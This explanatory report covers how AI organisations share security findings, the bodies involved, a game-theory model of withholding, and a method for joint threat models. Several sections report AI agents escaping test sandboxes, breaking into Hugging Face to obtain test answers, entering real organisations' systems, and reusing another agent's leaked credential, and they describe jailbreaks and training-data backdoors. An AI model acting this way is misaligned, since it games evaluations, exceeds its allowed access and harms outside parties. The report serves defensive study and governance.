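# Joint AI security research and threat modelling between organisations: forms of partnership, governance and law

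## What AI organisations share about security, and with whom

In joint AI security research, organisations that build, host, test or regulate AI systems pool what they know about attacks on those systems and the harm people could do with them. Much of this work relies on a shared threat model, a structured account of what the partners want to protect, who might attack it, by what route, and what defences are in place. Many of the partners are competitors, but they cooperate because the same attackers often target several firms at once and each firm sees only the traffic on its own systems.

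Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a typical case. The company found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and accused them of adversarial distillation, which means training a model on outputs collected at scale from another firm's model in breach of that firm's terms. According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from proxy services that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own interface and third-party cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary ones. Individual requests looked harmless, and the campaign became visible only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed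 at the same narrow ability.

Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and signs of common infrastructure, and in some cases other firms that had seen the same actors on their own platforms supported the attribution. It then passed indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. An indicator is a technical trace of hostile activity that others can search for, such as a network address or a payment method that recurs across accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with the three laboratories it accused and used the same post to argue for US export controls. It published totals and an approximate prompt but no logs, and none of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Still, Anthropic's main rivals evidently saw a common problem. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google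 Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the matter, the three US companies now exchange findings on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI has confirmed its part, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*.

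### What they share

Organisations exchange six kinds of material, including indicators and attack samples. The most familiar attack sample is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards. Every kind of material helps the recipient and exposes something about the owner.

| Material | Who gains from it | What it could reveal about its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack samples, such as the text of a jailbreak | Developers whose models may fall to the same input | Which inputs get past the owner's safeguards; customer data that sits in the same logs |
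| Indicators | Every platform that the attackers also use, cloud hosts included | What the owner records about its users and how it spots abuse |
| Weaknesses in models | Developers who train their models in similar ways | A working route into a product that the owner has yet to repair |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into networks | Developers a few months behind; governments | How far an unreleased model has come, and so when it may go on sale |
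| Test methods | Evaluators and smaller developers | What the owner does not test for; the answers, if the test leaks |
| Defences | Anyone who faces the same attack | Costly engineering, and hints for attackers on how to get round it |

Attack samples are worth sharing because they can work on more than one model. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere computed strings of text that bypassed the safeguards of openly available models, and some of the same strings worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers could not see. Indicators such as lists of accounts lose their value faster, and may be out of date before a partner has loaded them. When Anthropic banned an account in a proxy network, a new one replaced it, and when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A description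 of how the accounts behave should stay useful for longer.

News of a dangerous capability is probably the hardest information for AI organisations to share. It tells rivals about an unreleased product, and competition law limits such disclosures. It can also be very useful to rivals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that a developer learning of a new capability or risk elsewhere can revise its own safety levels and its policy on scaling up models.

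According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The FMF also used the exchange to write guidance and build evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security that could help either a legitimate user or an attacker. The update gives no counts and names no attack that a member stopped with another member's help, so it is good evidence that members share material but weak evidence of how much the sharing achieves.

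### Who takes part

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold most of the evidence. They have the usage logs and work with new models first, though they give some outside testers access before release. Cloud providers see other parts of the same attackers' activity, including the accounts and rented machines used in an operation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both developers and cloud providers. Security firms supply investigators and knowledge of older kinds of attack. University researchers invent many of the attack methods and can publish results that a company might prefer not to release. The Carnegie Mellon group told the affected companies about its attack strings before publishing them.

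Independent evaluators and government institutes test models from several developers, so they can see things that no single developer can. These institutes include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, describes a late July 2026 test in which AISI set AI agents to attack a simulated network and gave them live internet access. AISI counted 19 events in which agents acted outside the permitted range, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another developer. In one of the two, only AISI was in a position to see what both developers' agents did: OpenAI's model found an access credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view and used it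 in its own attempt.

When many parties want to exchange findings, they can use a hub, which is a neutral body that receives findings from its members and passes them on under common rules. Members then do not need a separate agreement with each of the others. The FMF plays this role for its six member companies.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three often-confused activities by timing, direction and purpose. Information sharing is ongoing, and usually happens voluntarily and before anything has gone wrong. Many parties exchange findings to learn and to prevent incidents. Incident reporting starts when a defined event has happened. The affected firm formally notifies an authority by a deadline, normally because the law requires it, and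 the authority uses the notice for oversight. Incident response is the work of stopping an attack and repairing the damage while events are still unfolding, with information going to whoever can help.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that if joining a sharing group could create a legal duty to report, members will hold back the early and ambiguous signals that make sharing worthwhile. It would leave near misses to voluntary channels and keep mandatory reports for events above a clear threshold, since a flood of minor notices could make serious ones harder to spot. It also warns that an authority that receives too many reports may have nobody to act on them. The Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, that it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself. However, its members are among the firms subject to reporting laws, and they have an interest in a high threshold.

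### One break-in, three processes

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 triggered all three processes, and each followed a separate course. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how an autonomous AI agent system entered through the company's data-processing pipeline, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff closed the entry route, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. They also used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. The commercial models they tried first refused because the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own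 machines. At that point, the company did not know who had attacked it.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that its investigation had traced the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards off. They escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI joined the response, shut down the prototype and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

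Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an official from that office told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion from the text of the law. California, New York and Illinois define such incidents identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get round controls, that it do so outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and that the episode show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

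Arnold and Llerena object that a firm or a regulator often cannot establish such facts without the investigation that a report is meant to prompt. They would make the duty depend on whether an event is likely to change what governments and the public understand about the risks. This conflicts with the FMF's preference for narrow and precise triggers, and the burden of such a wide duty depends largely on how much a report must contain. Under the present state laws, a date and a short summary come close to being enough, so a wide duty is easy to meet. A wide duty to deliver full technical analyses would be harder to meet, given that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

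Sharing findings brought further cases to light. OpenAI published preliminary findings while its inquiry was still running, and its competitor Anthropic acted on them within two days. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on July 23. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the intrusions. On July 27 Anthropic alerted Irregular, the security firm whose test environment had the faulty connection, and on July 29 Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident involving OpenAI's models.

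Anthropic also changed its threat model. A test range with only fictional targets had seemed low-risk because it held nothing worth stealing, but the company now treats a capable agent inside such a range as a threat in itself. Neither developer's account mentions the FMF or any other hub. The warning spread through a public post and a contractor that both companies happened to use, so formal membership is only one way to share such news.

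### From the first ISACs to the FMF

The idea of a hub is older than AI security. In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies through which one industry exchanges threat information. Financial firms opened theirs in 1999. AI developers followed in July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) to build trusted channels for information on AI safety and risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first the FMF did little more than arrange briefings, such as alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. After about a year of work on scope and legal protections, all the members signed the voluntary agreement announced in the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*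 in March 2025.

The events of summer 2026 led to new plans for sharing. In August more than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses involving both open and proprietary systems. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell, a security specialist, who says existing channels for software flaws fit badly because, when an agent uses access it should never have had, there may be no patch to issue and no signature to search for. In September an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The same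 three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

SAFE is still a draft. The FMF's exchange is already running, but it began with member firms only, and the first outsiders the FMF plans to admit are other frontier developers. Hugging Face, which was harmed by July's break-in, is not a member.

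## Deciding whether to join a partnership and in what form

An organisation deciding whether to join a partnership has to weigh what it expects to learn against what it will have to give away. If the partners are competitors, each can also profit from the other's findings while withholding its own, but if both do this, neither learns anything. A simple game-theory model shows when competitors will withhold their findings and how the partners can reduce the incentive to do so.

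### Why rivals withhold

Suppose two developers each make one finding a month that would help the other. Receiving a finding is worth b, and giving one away costs c. The cost covers staff time and legal review, and also whatever the rival learns about the giver's products and its methods of catching abuse. Let b > c > 0, so that both firms gain if both share. The first firm's result for a single month depends on what the two of them do:

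| | Second firm shares | Second firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First firm shares | b − c | −c |
| First firm withholds | b | 0 |

The first firm is better off by c if it withholds, whatever the second firm does. The same is true for the second firm, so neither shares and each misses a gain of b − c. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the same problem in AI safety as a whole, where all the laboratories would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes that it gains by acting alone.

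Repeated dealings can change this, because a firm that withholds now may receive nothing later. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on next month's results compared with this month's. A firm has a low d if it is impatient or expects the partnership to collapse soon. Suppose each firm shares until it notices that the other has withheld, and then stops for good. A firm that always shares gains b − c every month, for a weighted total of (b − c)/(1 − d). A firm that withholds gains b in the first month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b.

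Withholding is often hard to notice, though. If the partner needs k months to notice, the firm that withholds gains b in each of those months, for a total of b(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). The condition for sharing then becomes d^k ≥ c/b, which is harder to meet as the delay grows.

If each firm gains 10 a month from its partner's sharing (b) and loses 4 a month by sharing its own work (c), whether sharing lasts depends on how much weight each firm gives next month's payoff relative to this month's (d). If the partner notices withholding after one month and then stops sharing, the two firms can keep sharing as long as d is at least 0.4. If noticing takes four months, d has to be at least about 0.8. At d = 0.5, steady sharing is worth 12 in total, while withholding is worth 10 if the partner notices after one month and 18.75 if it takes four. Cutting c to 1 lowers the two thresholds to 0.1 and about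 0.56.

A firm that sees a one-in-four chance of the partnership ending before next month has a d of at most 0.75. With c = 4, that is enough if its partner notices withholding after one month, but not if the partner takes four months. With c = 1, it is enough in both cases. Partners can lower c fairly easily by removing customer data and product details from findings or by agreeing on legal terms that cover all exchanges. Detecting withholding sooner is harder, because a firm cannot see a finding that its partner never mentioned. It may discover the withholding only when it traces an attack and learns that its partner blocked the same accounts months earlier.

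Meeting the model's condition makes sharing possible, but if each firm expects the other to withhold, both will withhold at any value of d. The model also leaves out partial sharing, where a firm might send stale indicators to look cooperative. Nor does it account for the difficulty of telling whether a partner found nothing in a given month or withheld its findings. A firm that broke off at the first suspicion would therefore lose some honest partners.

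The model also omits any benefit to the firm that shares. Anthropic's public account of the distillation campaigns also helped the company argue for export controls, and a developer may want to prevent a disaster at a rival because regulators and customers would blame the whole industry. If such benefits outweigh the disadvantages of sharing, a firm will share even when it expects nothing back. However, neither firm counts what its findings would be worth to the public, so even two willing partners may share less than would be best for everyone.

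A hub can make sharing easier or harder to sustain. If six members each contribute a different finding every month, each incurs c once and receives five findings. If the hub expels a member as soon as it withholds, the threshold falls to c/(5b), or 0.08 with the original figures. But each contribution now reaches five rivals, which may raise c, and one silent member is harder to spot among six.

### What economists have derived about sharing and competition

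Two papers on the early ISACs examine these incentives in more detail. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) assume that each firm sets its security budget to minimise the sum of that budget and its expected losses from breaches, and that part of what one firm learns from its spending also protects the other. When the firms share information, each spends less than it would alone. Each can reach its old level of security for less money, but whether its security rises or falls depends on how strongly the shared knowledge reduces its risk. They also find that without some added incentive each firm will free-ride, relying on what others spend and contributing nothing, and that the industry then invests too little.

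In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) model two firms that compete for customers with substitutable products. The firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, while leaks of shared information drive some away. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the products are closer substitutes. Larger firms also gain more from sharing.

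On this account, fierce competition between AI developers could give them a reason to share security information. The result assumes that customers notice how secure a product is and that firms can see how much their rival shares before they set prices. Both assumptions look doubtful for AI. Few customers can tell how well a model resists jailbreaks, and firms may be slow to notice when a rival withholds information, which undermines sharing in the repeated model. Both papers are also theoretical and much older than the AI industry. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's warning about free-riding probably applies better to AI, because it assumes less about the market.

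### Five forms of partnership

A partnership's form affects how much an organisation loses by sharing a finding and how likely others are to notice if it withholds one. Five forms are in use, and many organisations take part in several at once.

| Form | Who decides | Who sees what | Speed and cost | Legal exposure | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agreement | The two firms, by contract | Only the two firms, in as much depth as they like | Slow to negotiate, fast afterwards; legal work for every pair | Highest under competition law, with no neutral party in between | Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models in 2025 |
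| Industry hub | Members, under common rules | All members, within agreed categories | About a year to set up the FMF's agreement; dues and staff | Lower if the hub filters material, but competition law still applies | Frontier Model Forum |
| Open consortium | A board of sponsors and technical committees | Everyone, attackers included | Months for each document; free to read, costly to sponsor | Low, because little is secret | Coalition for Secure AI |
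| Funded outside research | The funder picks projects, researchers carry them out | Researchers see what the funder provides; the public sees the results | Months to years; the price of the grants | Disputes over permission to test and the right to publish | AI Safety Fund |
| Government-hosted body | An agency, within what firms have agreed to | The agency sees all submissions; firms see what it sends back | Depends on agency staff and clearances; usually no fee | Public-records requests, regulatory use, export rules | CAISI's testing agreements |

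### Direct agreements and hubs

Direct agreements allow the closest cooperation. Felstead's examples include joint testing, sharing information about incidents and methods, pooling computing power, jointly building models for safety tests, setting common standards, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. He argues that two laboratories working directly can make binding commitments and share practical expertise, while a hub suits general principles, joint policy statements and some sharing of information. An agreed pause would probably worry competition authorities most, because it restricts output. Felstead adds that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter cooperation even when the fear has little basis in law.

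Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same risk. He thinks that frontier developers could save effort by sharing research on matters such as jailbreaks and misuse monitoring, but that antitrust law makes a third party necessary, either a government or a private governance body. A third party doesn't seem necessary in every case, since Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 without one and published their findings. But a single exercise with published results is much easier to defend than a continuing private exchange, for which Ball's advice looks sound.

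For routine findings, a hub also reduces negotiation. The FMF's six members signed one agreement, whereas separate agreements between each pair would have meant signing 15. But every member has to be comfortable with every other member seeing the material, so a hub tends to limit itself to narrow categories of material or a small membership, and the FMF has done both. Outsiders also find a private hub hard to judge. Felstead noted in November 2025 that very few details of how the FMF's members exchange information were public.

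### Open consortia and funded research

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) takes the opposite approach to membership. It started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Its main sponsors at the start were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal, and the other founders included Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI. CoSAI works to protect AI systems from threats such as model theft, poisoned training data and malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads. A board of sponsors sets its direction, and a technical steering committee oversees working groups on topics such as the software supply chain for AI, preparing security teams for AI-related attacks, and secure design for agents. Outsiders can contribute, and anyone can use the published guidance.

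Attackers can also read what CoSAI publishes, so it is a poor place to share live indicators or unrepaired weaknesses. A firm that needs to know the same day which accounts to block will get no help from this kind of body. Members contribute general engineering knowledge, which they lose little by sharing. Free-riding does little damage because an extra reader takes nothing away from the others, and sponsors, unlike readers, get a say in the practices that customers may later demand.

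MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, combines open and closed sharing. Its ATLAS knowledge base is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In October 2024 MITRE added an incident-sharing scheme. Organisations submit accounts of attacks or failures, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing them to a group of trusted members. Removing these details lets victims share incidents with less risk to their reputation, but it also removes some of the information that would help other firms search their own logs.

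Developers can fund outside researchers who are not their competitors. The AI Safety Fund, which Felstead describes as one of the FMF's initiatives, started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's founding companies and philanthropic donors, and gives grants to independent researchers. Published research helps every developer, so each would prefer another to pay for it. A common fund partly solves this free-rider problem. However, research is slow, and a grant does not in itself give researchers access to the logs or unreleased models that the most useful questions concern. Funders also influence the research agenda by choosing which proposals to support.

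### Partnerships hosted by governments

Governments can offer what companies cannot arrange among themselves, including classified intelligence and insight into several rivals' unreleased models. But they can also regulate, prosecute and restrict the firms that share information with them.

CAISI runs the main US programme of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the new agreements give the government access to the companies' models. The programme includes at least one major developer, xAI, that is not a member of the FMF, the industry hub. Each developer deals with CAISI separately, so the agency can compare rivals' models without any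 rival seeing another's unreleased product.

A company that works with CAISI may be dealing with a large part of the US government. CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which agencies develop evaluations, assess national security risks and attack models in joint exercises. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members in November 2024 came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, ten national laboratories, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce gives CAISI access to expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that it would struggle to build alone. A developer's agreement with CAISI should specify which of these agencies may see its model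 and what they may do with the results.

President Trump added another route on June 2, 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, and developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

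Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the action, called the trigger a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Regardless of how the government learned of that jailbreak, other developers have good reason to remember the case when they decide how much to report. In the model, the prospect of such an order raises c, perhaps by more than any fee or staff cost.

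The same executive order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War are working on it with industry (White House, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

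Trust depends partly on legal protection, which is unsettled. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies to check first whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects firms that share cyber threat information, covers their participation. If it does not, or if the law lapses, firms would have to rely on each programme's terms. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the act as close to expiry in mid-November. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the administration's approach to AI security relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the act makes possible.

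Infrastructure companies lost one form of protection when the Department of Homeland Security replaced its old advisory council for critical infrastructure with a new one, ANCHOR-CI. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the old council gave executives confidence that they could discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, but the new charter omits those protections. Companies that join a group at the government's invitation may therefore still face that exposure.

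Two other US agencies also offer partnerships. CISA runs the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing group of agencies and companies. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and how CISA uses that information (CISA, 2025). The NSA invites industry, national laboratories and academics to work with its AI security centre, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The centre's purpose is to protect AI in national security systems and the defence industry (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*), so it suits defence suppliers better than firms with a consumer product.

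### The AI-ISAC and the Paris Call

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new ISAC for AI (the AI-ISAC), to be set up by the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, and that it would probably let AI companies share threat information and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators. Nick Andersen of CISA said that officials wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they needed to set up "a separate, parallel group" later.

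At that point the centre was still what Andersen called a "pre-decisional memo", with several options and no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership, and wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. No launch appears to have followed. Meanwhile, the administration has put forward other bodies, including a new White House task force on AI. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) found that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. An organisation should not base its plans on the AI-ISAC for now.

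Outside the United States, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 addresses some of the same issues. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call is a declaration, so companies that sign it still need a channel for sending alerts. But it could help in negotiations, because a security team can point to its employer's public promise when colleagues object to sharing.

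### Existing channels or new ones

Companies have several places to take a finding, and the FMF would rather improve these than add to them. In testimony to a congressional committee on June 4, 2026, two days after the executive order, its director pointed to the developers' own links with CAISI, the FMF's agreement and the established ISACs. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that building on trusted relationships is faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The director instead asked the government for guidance on what antitrust and export law allow, and on when the public could obtain sensitive information that a company has volunteered. The director also called for channels to focus on the few signals that someone can act on.

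IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, made a related argument against the AI-ISAC in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or custom malware. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated groups, and the government can already pass its own intelligence to existing ISACs. Both organisations have an interest in this conclusion, since a new centre could compete with them for members and attention. IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing and malware works for attackers who use AI against ordinary companies, but it fits less well when the AI model is itself the target, or when an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test.

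Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, makes the fullest argument for creating a new organisation. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would let government and developers exchange classified information, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A developer can test its model's knowledge of viruses, but it cannot know which hostile groups are trying to make weapons or what they still lack. Intelligence agencies know more about these groups but little about what they type into a commercial model. Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and security-cleared staff to combine this information.

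Hersman would have companies share only material that bears on threats, such as suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and findings about a model's capabilities, and would exclude user logs that identify people. Firewalls would prevent regulators and law enforcement from using the material to punish the companies, and companies and government would share control of the centre. These terms address the fear that the June episode created, but they would be hard to guarantee, because a government that learns of an imminent danger from a company's report will be under great pressure to act on it. Clearances are another limit, because she expects few private staff, all of them US citizens, to obtain them. She suggests that the centre issue less sensitive versions of its reports for everyone else.

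Hersman and the FMF disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The FMF's testimony is mostly about cyber threats, and Hersman accepts that the channels for those are fairly well developed. She says her centre should fill gaps without replacing existing channels. The case for a new body is strongest where the information is classified and weakest for indicators and jailbreaks, which existing hubs can handle.

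Recent experience partly supports the FMF's point about speed. The AI-ISAC was still a memo after six months, whereas the White House announced Gold Eagle about six weeks after the president ordered it. Gold Eagle is new in name, but it works under existing legal authority and publishes flaws through VINCE, a platform CISA already used. Designating AI as critical infrastructure, which the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August, would be a much larger change. It would open federal threat intelligence and incident response services to the industry, with CISA in the lead. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), a former homeland security official predicted that agencies would fight over any such lead role.

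### The choice for three kinds of organisation

The first case is two rival developers of similar size. They face the same attackers, each has logs that the other lacks, and each could act on a warning within hours. They lose little by sharing indicators and jailbreaks, so they should join a common hub and use it routinely for these. News of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is harder to share. If it is worth 10 to the rival and the giver loses 8 by sharing it, sharing holds only if d is at least 0.8 when detection is quick, or about 0.95 when detection takes four months. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists such capabilities among the subjects on which members may exchange information, but the results the Forum has published mostly concern jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and safeguards, as one would expect from the model.

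The two developers would do better to take unreleased models to CAISI separately, after agreeing on who else in government may see them. For questions that need close technical work, such as whether one firm's tests find faults that the other's miss, they can add a direct agreement with a fixed subject and end date. The end date limits their legal risk but weakens the incentive to share, because a firm has less to lose by withholding near the end. They can offset this by exchanging material in stages, with each side making its next delivery only if the other has made its last one.

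A university group that studies attacks on models does not compete with the developers, and its members need to publish. Joining a confidential hub could prevent them from publishing, so funded research suits the group better. Before accepting money or access, it should obtain written permission to test, a fixed period for repairs after which it may publish, and an assurance that the funder cannot block unfavourable results. A grant from a pooled fund leaves it less dependent on any one company than a grant from a single developer. The group can also contribute to CoSAI or ATLAS, which takes little time or money. Classified government work would not suit most such groups, since it restricts publication and may exclude foreign students.

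The choice is hardest for a small developer that releases its models' weights for others to run. Ball notes that such developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently at little expense. The company would therefore gain a great deal from others' warnings but has few indicators to offer in return. Suppose a large developer gains 2 a month from the small company's findings and gives up 4 to provide its own. It loses 2 every month, so a direct exchange will never be attractive to it, however patient it is.

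The small developer can invite researchers to test its open-weight models before release and trade the results with closed developers, who would otherwise have to produce such findings themselves. Outsiders can study open weights in full, and the Carnegie Mellon attack strings showed that a weakness found in an open model can also affect commercial ones.

For now, a small firm should start with options open to firms of any size. CoSAI's guidance is free, and MITRE accepts incident reports. Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, the US national cyber director told reporters, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum is an option for later, since other frontier companies come first. A small firm also needs at least one person with time to act on warnings. Otherwise b is close to zero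 and membership only adds to its costs. Its most useful direct partner may be a cloud provider that runs its models for customers, because the provider can see misuse that the developer cannot.

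## Building a threat model that several organisations can use

Organisations that decide to cooperate must still agree on what they are defending against. A company writing a threat model for itself can leave a lot unsaid, because its engineers know the system and can check the logs. Its rivals can do neither, so a joint model has to define its terms and show how much evidence supports each entry.

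### The procedure

Partners begin by agreeing on which system to model and where its boundary lies. They might model only the finished product that customers reach over the internet, or everything from data collection onwards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), for example, studies secret tampering with frontier models. Its boundary includes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data, and the machines that train and run it.

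The partners then list the assets inside the boundary, which normally include model weights, training data, safeguards and customer data. For each asset, they note whether they fear loss of secrecy, unauthorised change or loss of service, because a defence against one may not protect against another. Strict limits on who can copy a model's weights, for example, won't stop someone from planting harmful text in its training data.

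Partners then describe attackers by their resources and aims rather than by name, because the evidence for an attacker's identity is often disputed. An attacker's money, skill and access determine which attacks it can attempt. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). A usable entry would be "a small team without inside access that wants a coding model to write insecure software".

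For each attacker, the partners trace a path to the asset. The small team might write text containing a trigger phrase and post it in public code repositories. The developer collects the text, its filters miss it, and the model learns to misbehave when the phrase appears in its input. Months later, somebody types the phrase. The attack fails if any of these steps fails, so the partners could place a defence at any of them.

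The partners attach evidence and a level of confidence to each path. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 used public repositories to get text into the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model that let users bypass its safeguards. They also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Partners could therefore have high confidence that poisoning training data works, and somewhat less that it works on the largest models. They would have low confidence in a more ambitious attack, in which the attacker trains a model to scheme on their behalf without any trigger, because Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the ability.

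To map defences, the partners match each existing or planned measure to the step it would block. Banerjee and Aarne propose defending against tampering by securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use in case the other checks missed something. The partners can then discuss any step that has no defence.

Finally, the partners record their disagreements, with each side's reasons, and set a date to revise the threat model. A recorded disagreement is more useful than vague wording that everyone can sign, because the partners can later check each position against new evidence. They should also agree on which events would bring the revision forward, such as a new route of attack.

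### What changes when several organisations take part

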